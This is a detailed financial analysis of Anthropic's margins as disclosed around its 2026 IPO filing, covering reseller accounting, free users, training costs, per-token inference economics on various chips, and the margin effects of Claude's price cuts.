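Anthropic could reach Rolfes's 70% margin without making Claude cheaper to run if it sold more of the capacity it already pays for. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, named the share of compute that earns money as one of the main variables for Anthropic's margin and expected that share to rise. But Anthropic would need enough customers at current prices to fill the capacity, and it would have to give training a smaller share.

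### Where the 85% comes from

The 85% margin that Palazzolo drew from the filing in October is almost certainly the serving margin for the first half of 2026, since Hawthorne's split gives the same figure. If so, it excludes the costs of training, research and serving free users, as well as anything Anthropic pays resellers.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and the costs of AI, used the same figure the day after the filing. The journalist 许 reported in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* that the firm's analysts put Anthropic's inference margin at 85%, its margin on compute at 41% and its incremental gross margin at almost 90%. 许 cautioned that these measures are not interchangeable.

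The analysts did not show how they reached the 41%. It is lower than the 45% for the first half and close to the 42% for the third quarter, whose results Anthropic had not yet filed. The 41% may have been SemiAnalysis's own estimate for that quarter.

The incremental margin is the share Anthropic keeps of each additional dollar of revenue, and 90% is compatible with an average of 85%. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion from the first quarter to the second. If serving that extra revenue cost 10 cents per dollar, the serving bill rose by about $0.7 billion. For the two quarters to add up to $2.4 billion, it must have been about $0.9 billion in the first and $1.5 billion in the second. The serving margin would then have risen from 82% to 87%. (SemiAnalysis did not publish this calculation.)

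### Cloud resellers and gross revenue

The largest cost missing from the 85% is probably the cloud companies' share of sales. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces, mainly Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, according to 许. In June, Rolfes had thought Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30%.

Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue, which is called gross accounting. It lists the cloud company's share under sales and marketing, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Under net accounting, it would record only the part it keeps as revenue. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on whether the AI company or the cloud company is the primary provider.

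Suppose a customer spends $1 on Claude through a cloud company that keeps 20 cents, and running the model costs Anthropic 15 cents. Anthropic has 65 cents left under every method, but the margin varies:

| Treatment of the cloud company's 20 cents | Revenue | Direct costs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing cost | $1.00 | $0.15 | 85% |
| Direct cost | $1.00 | $0.35 | 65% |
| Never counted as revenue | $0.80 | $0.15 | 81% |

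Across the whole company the effect is smaller, because about half of sales are direct. If the cloud companies kept 20% of the sales made through them, which are 48% of the total, they would take almost 10 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue. Counting that as a direct cost would lower the first-half serving margin from 85% to about 76%. Reporting revenue net of the cloud companies' share would lower the margin only to 84%, but would reduce reported revenue by almost a tenth.

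The 20% rate is an assumption based on Rolfes's example, and the real rates differ between partners. It is at least compatible with the accounts, since 10 cents per dollar would have been about $1.6 billion in the third quarter, when Anthropic had $3.9 billion of expenses other than compute, staff and donations.

There is also evidence that resellers profit well from these sales. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis found that the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business rose by 2.13 percentage points in a single quarter, and attributed the rise mainly to higher customer spending on Claude through Bedrock. If Amazon's share of these sales covers some of the chips that run Claude as well as a commission, part of Anthropic's inference cost is recorded under sales and marketing. The 85% figure would then be too high even as a measure of serving costs.

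### Free users

The 85% figure excludes the cost of inference for people who use Claude without paying. One can argue that this cost is marketing, since some of them later subscribe, or that it is part of running a service with a free version.

Hawthorne's split combines free use with training and research in a single $6.5 billion figure, so the effect of free use on the serving margin can only be illustrated. If free users accounted for a tenth of that figure, or $650 million, counting their cost would lower the first-half serving margin by 4 points, to 81%. Counting the reseller payments as well would lower it to about 72%.

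The choice matters more for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August, according to Sacra. Free users lower OpenAI's margins, according to the SemiAnalysis discussion that 许 reported.

### Earlier and rival estimates

Published margins for Anthropic range from minus 94% to plus 85%. Much of that range reflects how fast the business changed. The investor Tunguz gives a gross margin of minus 94% for 2024, or $1.94 of compute for every dollar of revenue. On revenue of $386 million, that is about $750 million of compute. Anthropic's total compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to about $7.3 billion in 2025, and a constant growth rate between those years would put 2024 at almost $1.8 billion. The minus 94% figure therefore probably excludes most of the compute used for training.

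Anthropic's 2025 gross margin depends mainly on how much compute is counted as a cost of serving customers. Rolfes cited a reported margin of about 40%, but subtracting all $7.3 billion of compute from $4.585 billion of revenue gives minus 59%. Training can explain most of the difference. A 40% margin implies about $2.75 billion of direct costs, and *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous compilation of press figures, puts training at $4.1 billion. That leaves about $0.45 billion of the compute bill for free users and everything else. The compilation is a weak source, but the figures fit together well.

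Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, write that SemiAnalysis builds its estimates from the bottom up, by product, price tier and type of customer. In May, the firm put Anthropic's inference margin at 70%, up from 38%, according to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), in *SemiAnalysis*. The economist Brad DeLong says the rise took place within a year and attributes it to better hardware and software.

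Revenue per megawatt of computing capacity gives a rough check on that rise. SemiAnalysis's analysts said in October that Anthropic's revenue from inference had grown from about $16 million per megawatt the year before to more than $60 million. Their colleague Dylan Patel, whom Tunguz quotes, puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. At $10 million, the margin would have risen from 38% to at least 83%, close to the firm's own figures. At $15 million, it would have risen from 6% to at least 75%. (This check combines two SemiAnalysis statements and may not be how the firm did its sums.)

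SemiAnalysis's 70% margin estimate from May looks too low compared with the filed accounts. If it was right for the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.4 billion on serving customers in that quarter and only $1.0 billion in the second, which is hard to believe because revenue more than doubled. Either SemiAnalysis overestimated the cost of inference or it included costs that the 85% figure leaves out, such as the cost of serving free users.

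Forecasts of Anthropic's gross margin for 2028 also differ. In March, Bajarin and Weinbach (2026) estimated in *Anthropic and the Intelligence Utility Thesis* that it would rise from about 50% to 58%, while the consensus was somewhere in the 70s. They based their forecast on chip prices, expected improvements in hardware and the terms of business contracts. Patience reported that Anthropic itself projected a rise from roughly 50% to 77%.

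Both forecasts quickly became outdated. Anthropic's projection assumed revenue of $70 billion in 2028, but its run rate had passed that by October 2026. The serving margin was well above 58% in the first half of 2026, even after generous allowances for resellers and free users. Bajarin and Weinbach could still be right, but only if prices fall faster than costs over the next two years.

| Estimate | Published | Period | Costs counted | Margin |
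|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | Undated | 2024 | Compute, probably without most training | −94% |
| Rolfes, citing reports | March 2026 | 2025 | Probably excludes training | About 40% |
| Bajarin and Weinbach | March 2026 | 2028 | Forecast built from inference costs | 58% |
| SemiAnalysis, in bayesiansapien | May 2026 | Spring 2026 | Inference | 70% |
| Anthropic's projection, in Patience | June 2026 | 2028 | Gross margin, definition unclear | 77% |
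| Rolfes | June 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | All compute | 44% |
| Palazzolo | October 2026 | First half of 2026 | Inference for paying customers | 85% |
| SemiAnalysis, in 许 | October 2026 | Not stated | All compute | 41% |

The 40-point gap between the two main measures of margin for the first half of 2026, 45% and 85%, comes entirely from different definitions. The treatment of resellers and free users could account for another 10 to 15 points. The rise from about 40% in 2025 to 85% mostly reflects a real change in the business. Disagreements about facts are smaller, at up to about 15 points for the serving margin this spring and 19 points for the 2028 forecasts.

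### Is training a running cost?

Anthropic's sales depend heavily on new models. Models released in the six months to 30 September accounted for more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to the filing cited in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026). Armstrong compares the business to Hollywood, where a studio is only as good as its next film, and describes a frontier model as an asset with a six-month half-life.

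The figures don't quite support the half-life, because total revenue was growing so quickly. Models released before April earned all of the first quarter's $4.73 billion. In the third quarter, they earned less than 20% of $16.96 billion, or under $3.4 billion. Their sales therefore fell by at least 28% in six months, which is fast but may be well short of half.

Most of those customers probably moved to newer versions of Claude. We can't tell from the figures how many would have stayed with the old models if Anthropic had released nothing, or how many would have left for a competitor. 许 reports that large companies often have to certify a model internally before they switch, which would slow their departure.

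Anthropic seems to regard constant improvement as necessary. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build its own models faster.

The argument against counting training as a running cost is that much of the spending pays for growth. Patel described Anthropic as spending $10 on inference capacity, earning $50 and then choosing to put the profit into training. On this view, training is an investment, and the amount reflects Anthropic's ambitions more than the cost of its current sales.

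A compromise is to charge each period's revenue with the cost of the models that earned it. Suppose that the models Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026 were the product of its training and research in the second half of 2025. Compute in that half-year cost about $5.0 billion. If 62% of it went on something other than paying customers, as the figures for the whole of 2025 suggest, the cost of building those models was about $3.1 billion, or 19 cents per dollar of first-half revenue. Adding the 15 cents for inference leaves a margin of 66%. (This is a rough calculation: models take varying amounts of time to build, and the 62% includes free users.)

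The compromise answers the objection that Anthropic is charging today's customers for tomorrow's larger models, but it still counts training as a recurring cost. The 66% margin is 21 points above the margin after all compute because training and research spending roughly doubled from one half-year to the next. If that spending stopped growing, the two measures would converge, but at a higher level only if revenue kept rising.

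### Comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 include a conventional cost of revenue. The reporter Ed Zitron made the accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its total costs as $34 billion. Microsoft received about 81% of the cost of revenue and close to half of all costs.

Combined with these figures, the 33% gross margin that Rolfes gave for OpenAI implies a cost of revenue of about $8.8 billion, of which Microsoft received about $7.1 billion. But OpenAI paid Microsoft half of its total costs, or $17 billion, so it left almost $10 billion of those payments out of its cost of revenue. Most of that was probably compute for training, though some may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales.

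The right comparison for OpenAI's 33% is therefore Anthropic's 40% for the same year, not Rolfes's 44%. Subtracting every payment to Microsoft from OpenAI's revenue gives a margin of about minus 30%, compared with minus 59% for Anthropic after all compute. OpenAI also bought computing from other suppliers, so its margin after all compute could be lower. Still, Anthropic may have had the higher serving margin in 2025 but the lower margin after all compute, because it spent so much on training relative to its sales.

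The two companies' revenue figures are not fully comparable either. When a customer buys $1 of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI records only its own cut of about 20 cents, according to Patience. But in Rolfes's example, OpenAI keeps 80%. The first arrangement probably covers sales by Microsoft, and the second covers sales by OpenAI itself. On a sale by Microsoft, OpenAI would report about a fifth of the revenue that Anthropic would report for the same transaction. If Microsoft also paid for the computing, OpenAI's margin on that revenue would be close to 100%.

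## What does it cost Anthropic to produce a token?

Anthropic has never published its cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the S-1 omits the number of tokens the company's models process and the revenue and cost per token. Outsiders have to estimate the cost from chip prices and how fast the chips run models.

In July, Rolfes estimated a serving cost of $6 to $8 per million output tokens, which is plausible for a large model. The margin he derived from it is less reliable because he left out input tokens, which can bring in most of the revenue when AI agents do the work.

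### How a model answers a request

A model first reads the whole prompt in a single parallel pass called prefill. The chips are most efficient when they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, as they do here, so reading a token costs little.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Engineers call this stage decode. At every step, the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) from memory. They do only a couple of calculations with each weight, so the speed of writing depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second.

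According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026), Nvidia's H100 chip can carry out about 591 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Generating text for a single user requires only about four per byte, so more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle.

Providers get around this by batching requests. A chip can use each weight it fetches for many customers' answers before fetching the next, which spreads the cost of reading the model across those customers. Yuan and Long estimate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy.

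Many recent models need far more users than that. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so two users often need different weights. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts in a layer, which multiplies the number of users needed by 32, to about 4,700. A single server doesn't have enough memory for that many conversations, so large operators spread the model across dozens or hundreds of chips.

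Batching doesn't help with the memory of the conversation itself. For every token it has read or written, a model stores intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache so that it does not have to compute them again. Each user has a separate cache, and the chips reread it to write each new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its size when each number takes up two bytes:

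Cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

Layers are the model's successive processing stages, and heads are the parts of each layer that draw on earlier text. The first 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value, and the last for using two bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so its cache takes up about half a megabyte per token. A 60,000-token prompt, the length in Rolfes's reference task, would fill about 31 of the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. Newer models often compress the cache, but it still grows with the conversation.

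*HiKV* (2026), a paper on a smaller Llama model, found that in long conversations the cache accounted for about 20% of memory traffic when the model served one request and over 90% when it served 64. At that point, adding users does little to reduce the cost per token. The cache also takes up memory, and according to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), memory, not arithmetic, limits how many requests a chip can serve at once.

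### From chip-hours to dollars per million tokens

The cost per million tokens is the hourly cost of the chips divided by the number of tokens, in millions, that they produce in an hour. Yuan and Long work this out for DeepSeek-R1 on one server and on a large cluster, using H100 chips in both cases:

| | One server (8 chips) | Cluster (96 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost | $21 | $252 |
| Output tokens per second | about 270 | about 267,500 |
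| Output tokens per hour | 0.98 million | 963 million |
| Cost per million output tokens | about $21 | $0.26 |

The server generates 17 tokens per second for each of 16 users, while the cluster generates 2,787 tokens per second per chip. Both run the same model on chips that cost about $2.60 an hour each, so the 80-fold difference in cost per token comes almost entirely from how well the operator uses the chips.

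The server costs $21 an hour. About $20 of that is its $350,000 purchase price spread over two years, and only $1 is electricity. The cost of a token therefore depends much more on how long the model occupies the chips than on how much power they draw.

The paper promotes a rival chip for small buyers, so Yuan and Long had a reason to make a single Nvidia server look expensive. They acknowledge that the same server could produce tokens for $9.41 per million if it served 100 users at once, but each user would get only six tokens per second, which is slower than most people read.

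The $0.26 is probably too low for a real business. It covers generating output but not reading prompts, and assumes that the cluster is busy day and night. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% took only the model and the number of tokens as inputs, so they could not account for idle time. 22V Research assumed that Anthropic uses 60% of its capacity. At that rate, the cluster's cost would rise to about $0.44 per million tokens.

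The cost of a chip-hour is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a very large cloud company that owns it, less than half of Yuan and Long's figure. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) assumes a rental price of $2 an hour.

Speed is expensive too. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, runs DeepSeek-R1 for about 5 cents per million tokens when each user gets 95 tokens per second. At 240 tokens per second, the cost is 67 cents. The faster setting serves about 23 users at once instead of 690, so fewer people share each reading of the weights. (SemiAnalysis labels these costs inconsistently, as per output token in one place and per total token in another, but the 13-fold increase holds either way.)

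Anthropic's cost per token therefore depends partly on demand. Strauss and O'Reilly write that Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and they compare it to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. An extra request on a half-empty server costs Anthropic almost nothing, but the average token costs much more if servers stay half empty than if they are full.

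### PitchBook's estimate of $6 to $8

Rolfes divided $7, the midpoint of his range, by the list price of output tokens and subtracted the result from 1 to get the margin. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million tokens at the time, which gives a margin of 1 − 7/25, or 72%. The ends of his range give 68% and 76%. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic then offered only to selected customers, cost $50 per million, which gives a margin of 86% at the midpoint.

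He did not explain where the $6 to $8 came from. At $2.60 per chip-hour, the $7 midpoint pays for about 2.7 hours, so each H100 would have to generate roughly 104 tokens per second to match his estimate. That is three times the per-chip rate on Yuan and Long's server but only about a twenty-seventh of the rate on their cluster.

A rate of 104 is possible. Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models, but Opus may well be much larger than DeepSeek-R1, and long prompts slow down token generation. But Anthropic also has newer chips than the H100 and enough customers to fill large clusters. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

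A bigger problem is that Rolfes applied the same $7 serving cost to seven models from five companies, which makes his margin for Mythos 5 doubtful. If Mythos costs twice as much to run as Opus, as its price might suggest, its serving cost is $14 and its margin is 72%, the same as Opus's.

For cheap models, the $7 cost figure is probably too high. Rolfes used it to calculate a margin of minus 65% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which has an output price of $4.25, and concluded that the cheapest models sell below cost. But a model that cost ten times as much to run as DeepSeek-R1 on the 96-chip cluster would still cost only $2.60 per million output tokens. Meta may be subsidising Muse Spark, but Rolfes's calculation cannot show it, because the $7 is not an estimate of what Muse Spark costs to run.

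### Adding the input tokens

Rolfes calculates margins by comparing the cost of output tokens with their price. But in his reference task, input accounts for half of the 60 cents an Opus customer pays. At $7 per million tokens, generating the 12,000 output tokens costs Anthropic 8.4 cents.

He gave no cost for reading. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* gives a starting estimate, which assumes that a model uses one trillion parameters (also called weights) for each token, with two arithmetic operations per parameter. Reading a million tokens then takes 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. An Nvidia GB200 chip using 4-bit numbers and running at 60% of its maximum speed needs about 5.6 minutes for this, which costs $0.40 at $4.30 an hour. With 8-bit numbers, the chip works at about half the speed and the cost doubles to $0.80.

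The table shows how the cost of reading affects the margin on the whole task. (Neither Rolfes nor Anthropic published these margins.)

| Cost per million input tokens | Reading 60,000 tokens | Writing 12,000 tokens | Total cost | Margin on 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 cents | 8.4 cents | 8.4 cents | 86% |
| $0.40 | 2.4 cents | 8.4 cents | 10.8 cents | 82% |
| $0.80 | 4.8 cents | 8.4 cents | 13.2 cents | 78% |
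| $1.40 | 8.4 cents | 8.4 cents | 16.8 cents | 72% |

The margin would fall to Rolfes's 72% only if reading cost $1.40 per million tokens, considerably more than this calculation suggests. He may instead have meant the $7 to cover the whole cost of a request, including the prompt, in which case the first row applies and the margin is 86%. Either way, a customer who ran this task on Opus at list price was probably more profitable for Anthropic than the July note implied.

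### Reconciling 72% with 44%

Rolfes published two margins for Anthropic within six weeks, 72% and 44%, which are consistent because they measure different things. The 72% is a serving margin for one model at list price. The 44%, from the June note, is the whole company's margin after all compute costs, including training.

Combining them shows what he would have had to believe about training. If serving customers costs 28 cents per dollar of revenue and all compute costs 56 cents, the other 28 cents must go on training, research and free users. The second column below gives the split that Hawthorne took from the accounts:

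| Per dollar of revenue | Rolfes's two estimates combined | Accounts, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 28 cents | 15 cents |
| Training, research and free use | 28 cents | 40 cents |
| Left after all compute | 44 cents | 45 cents |

Rolfes's figures nearly match the accounts in total, but they imply that paying customers used half of Anthropic's compute, almost twice the share in the accounts.

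Input tokens could explain most of the difference. If reading them costs $0.40 per million, the reference task costs 18 cents per dollar to serve, which is much closer to 15. I would be careful with this match because the accounts also cover cheaper models, subscriptions and discounted sales, while the calculation assumes that every customer pays list price for Opus.

### Agents and caching

The reference task has five input tokens for every output token, but the ratio can be much higher for real agents. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports a ratio of about 300 to 1 in SemiAnalysis's own use of Claude Code.

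The ratio is high because an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so after dozens of steps it has read the early part dozens of times.

Caching removes most of this repeated work. If the provider keeps the KV cache between steps, the model only has to process what is new. *DualPath* (2026) describes an agent session with a 30,300-token prompt, 99% of which came from the cache, so the model had to process only about 300 tokens. The cached data still has to move from storage to the chips, which creates a bottleneck that the *DualPath* system is designed to relieve.

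Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, or $0.50 per million on Opus. Nishball and colleagues calculated that they paid an average of about $0.99 per million tokens for Opus 4.7, input and output combined, because more than 90% of their input came from the cache.

Suppose an agent reads 300 million tokens, 91% of them from the cache, and writes one million. At Opus prices, Anthropic takes in about $297: $137 for cached input, $135 for new input and $25 for output. Rolfes based his 72% on the output price, but output accounts for only 8% of that revenue.

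The cost of a session like this is harder to estimate. Output tokens cost more than usual because the chips reread a long cache to write each one. But even if they cost the full $25 that the customer pays, and new input costs $0.40 per million, Anthropic spends only about $36. That leaves a margin of 88% before the cost of storing and moving the cache. For the margin to fall to 72%, storage and movement would have to cost about $0.17 per million cached tokens, a third of what the customer pays for them. (These calculations leave out any extra charge for writing to the cache.)

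This also means we cannot tell from the accounts whether $7 is right. If all customers bought the reference task at list price, a serving cost of 15 cents per dollar would put the cost of output tokens at $3.50 to $5.50 per million, below Rolfes's range. If they all ran long agent sessions, output could cost well over $7 and the accounts would look the same.

Agents can be cheap to serve on open models too. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* replays recorded coding sessions on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. On the GB300, a million tokens cost about 1 cent at 70 tokens per second per user and 3 cents at 111. At a price of $0.99 and a serving margin of 85%, Claude would cost about 15 cents to serve for the same number of tokens.

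Part of that gap may come from Claude's size. The benchmark also uses the hourly cost of owning chips, which is lower than the price Anthropic pays to rent most of its chips. SemiAnalysis warns that its method makes systems that read and write on separate chips look cheaper than they are, because it divides by only one of the two groups of chips.

### Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. In the discussion reported by 许, Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis said this lets the company benefit quickly from new hardware, provided its engineers can write good software for each type of chip.

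The potential saving is large. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning the TPU v7 (Ironwood), the newest Google chip on its list, at $1.03 an hour, compared with $2.31 for the GB300. Writing depends on memory bandwidth, and the TPU delivers 7.37 terabytes per second to the GB300's 8 or so, so bandwidth costs roughly half as much on the TPU.

But $1.03 is the owner's cost. When Anthropic rents TPUs through Google's cloud, Google adds its own profit, so Anthropic may get only part of the saving. Anthropic has begun to lease some equipment directly, which could bring its cost closer to the owner's.

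Bajarin and Weinbach forecast in March that Ironwood and Amazon's Trainium3 could cut the compute cost per token by 50% to 65%. A 65% cut would lower a serving cost of $7 to $2.45 and raise Rolfes's margin for Opus from 72% to 90%. Anthropic has not published its costs on either chip. 22V Research expects custom chips supplied through Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, to account for more than 70% of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade.

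The best chip also depends on the job. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user cost $1.41 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 and $5.92 on its GB200, though both chips are from the same family. In the coding-session benchmark, the GB300 was about four times as cost-efficient as the B300 at 70 tokens per second, but at 151 tokens per second the B300 was cheaper. A company with several kinds of chip can run each job on the one that suits it.

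### Smaller models

A smaller model costs less to run because the chips do fewer calculations and fetch less data. Reading a million tokens costs $0.40 for a model that uses a trillion parameters per token and $0.02 for one that uses 50 billion, by the method used above for input tokens.

The cost of producing a token depends mostly on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Nesov argues in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the total number of parameters matters much less, as long as the model fits comfortably on the hardware. This is true for a company with Anthropic's volume of requests. A small operator still has to buy enough memory for every expert, including those that few of its users need, which is why Yuan and Long's single server is so expensive.

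Moving easy work to a smaller model cuts Anthropic's costs, but it also cuts revenue, because Anthropic charges less for smaller models. Nishball and colleagues think Anthropic earns its best margins on its most expensive products. If so, a shift towards smaller models would lower the average margin even though the average token would cost less to produce.

### How fast are serving costs falling?

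Rolfes assumed in July that each generation of technology makes serving two to three times cheaper. SemiAnalysis's benchmarks suggest much faster progress, at least under good conditions. Nishball and colleagues report that the best GB300 system produces about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best H100 system, or 32 times as many if it uses 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support directly. A GB300 costs about 70% more to own and run than an H100, so the cost per token falls by a factor of about 10, or 19 with 4-bit numbers.

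Much of the progress comes from software. On the same B300 chip, three techniques together raised DeepSeek-R1's output from about 1,000 tokens per second to 14,000. Engineers spread the model's experts over many chips, used separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing responses, and had the model predict several tokens at a time. Anthropic may have been using similar methods for some time, in which case it cannot make the same saving again.

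Costs continued to fall this autumn. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash became 56% cheaper to run on the B300 than it was on 2 October, and 40% cheaper on an AMD chip than on 12 October. Both reductions took two months at most and required no change of hardware.

Converge Digest reports an even larger drop, with a cost per token up to 35 times lower on the GB300 than on the H100's generation of chips. This best case applies to agents that need quick answers. For long contexts, the GB300 was only 1.5 times cheaper per token than the GB200, its immediate predecessor.

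Rising chip prices cancel some of the improvement. By May, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 40% from its low in October 2025, according to Nishball and colleagues, and memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. A chip that produces twice as many tokens but costs 40% more per hour lowers the cost per token by 30%, instead of the 50% it would save at the same hourly price. Anthropic's expensive short-term compute in the third quarter also offset some of the improvement.

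Even so, costs have probably fallen faster than prices. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in November 2025, and Nishball and colleagues believe its margin on Opus rose anyway.

22V Research expects something similar over the next few years. It assumed that in 2026 Anthropic would sell one gigawatt, half of its capacity, for $45 billion, at an average of $1.75 per million tokens. In its later scenario, the price falls to $1.00, but Anthropic sells 3.5 gigawatts for more than $200 billion because newer chips produce more tokens per watt. 22V puts the annual price of capacity in recent contracts at $16 million per megawatt. At that rate, the serving margin would rise from 64% to at least 72% even though tokens sell for less (the margin calculation is not 22V's).

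Lower token costs do not always lead to higher margins, though. *Inference economics of language models* found that providers of Meta's open Llama 3 models charged less than twice what they would pay to rent the chips, which leaves a margin below 50%. Any provider can offer Llama, so competition forces providers to pass much of the saving on to customers. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners sell Claude, so Anthropic can keep more of the saving as long as customers think rival models are not good enough to replace Claude.

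## How do Claude's prices and plans shape the margin?

Anthropic cut the list price of its Opus model by 20% in September 2026. If a model with a 72% serving margin sells for 20% less but costs the same to run, its margin drops to 65%. The effect on the company's overall margin depends on how much cheaper the new model is to run, how much more customers use it, and how many of them pay by the token.

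### List prices

In mid-November, Anthropic's *Pricing* page gave these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Output in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
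| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 | $1.25 |

Fable, the most expensive model, is meant for the hardest work, and Haiku is meant for simple work in large volumes. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50.

Customers who can wait get a 50% discount for sending requests in a batch. Using Rolfes's figure of about $7 for serving a million output tokens, Opus output sold for $10 per million would earn a 30% margin. But Anthropic can run batches on chips that would otherwise sit idle, so the extra cost is probably well below $7. The discount may therefore lower the average margin but still increase profit.

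In fast mode, Anthropic charges double for output that arrives up to 2.5 times as fast. In SemiAnalysis's benchmark, a similar speed-up multiplied DeepSeek-R1's cost per token by 13. Claude's costs may rise much less, but if they more than double, the margin falls.

### From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

Opus 5.5 went on sale on 22 September at $4 and $20, down from $5 and $25 for Opus 5. The table shows what the lower output price does to the margin at three serving costs. (The costs are illustrations.)

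| Serving cost per million output tokens | Margin at $25 | Margin at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| $7.00 | 72% | 65% |
| $5.60 | 78% | 72% |
| $3.75 | 85% | 81% |

To keep its margin, Anthropic has to cut its serving cost by the same 20%, from $7 to $5.60. At a cost of $7, it earned $18 per million tokens before the price cut and $13 after it. To earn $18 again, it would have to lower the cost much further, to $2. Alternatively, it could keep its total profit the same by selling 38% more tokens at a profit of $13 per million.

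Some indirect evidence suggests that the cost did fall. *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the new model writes more than 30% faster than Opus 5. If the same chips serve the same number of users 30% faster, the cost per output token falls by 23%, slightly more than the price did. But Anthropic could also have gained speed by serving fewer users at once, which would have raised the cost.

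The cut was larger for customers who run agents. Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the price of cached input fell 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. For the long agent session in the previous section, the customer's bill falls 38%, from about $297 to $183. If the session costs Anthropic $36, the margin falls from 88% to 80%. If storing and moving the cache costs enough that the old margin was 72%, the new one is about 55%.

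Opus 5.5 also uses fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the saving on typical workloads at 40%, which is twice the cut in the main token prices. If the whole difference comes from using fewer tokens, the model needs 25% fewer of them for the same work, and Anthropic's costs for that work fall by 25% too. Work that used to bring in $1 and cost 28 cents to serve now brings in 60 cents and costs 21 cents. The margin is 65%, as in the table, but the profit falls from 72 cents to 39. Customers would have to give Claude 85% more work to make up for that. (If cheaper cached input accounts for part of the 40%, token use fell by less than a quarter and the margin is lower.)

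The saving from Opus 5.5 depends on a setting called effort, which controls how much the model works on a request before answering. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the model costs less than Opus 5 at the default setting but more at maximum effort. Since every token price fell by at least 20%, Opus 5.5 must use over 25% more tokens than Opus 5 at maximum effort.

Customers can also pay more without any change in the price per token. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying that the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for Claude 4.7 and later makes about 30% more tokens from the same text. The price per token did not change, so the same document became about 30% more expensive to process. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reported that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than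 Opus 4.6 at identical token prices.

The September cut roughly reversed this increase. A page of text costs about 4% more on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 4.6 (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Processing the extra tokens also takes chip time, so the new tokenizer did not necessarily raise the percentage margin.

### PitchBook's price forecast

Anthropic had kept Opus at $5 and $25 for ten months, since *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced that price in November 2025. In his note of 20 July, Rolfes gave a 70% probability that Anthropic would hold its flagship price. He would consider the market to be in a price war if Anthropic or OpenAI cut flagship prices by 15% or more before 31 August.

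Anthropic released Opus 5 four days later at an unchanged price, Verdict reported. The price was still the same on 31 August, so the forecast was correct. The 20% cut came 22 days after the deadline.

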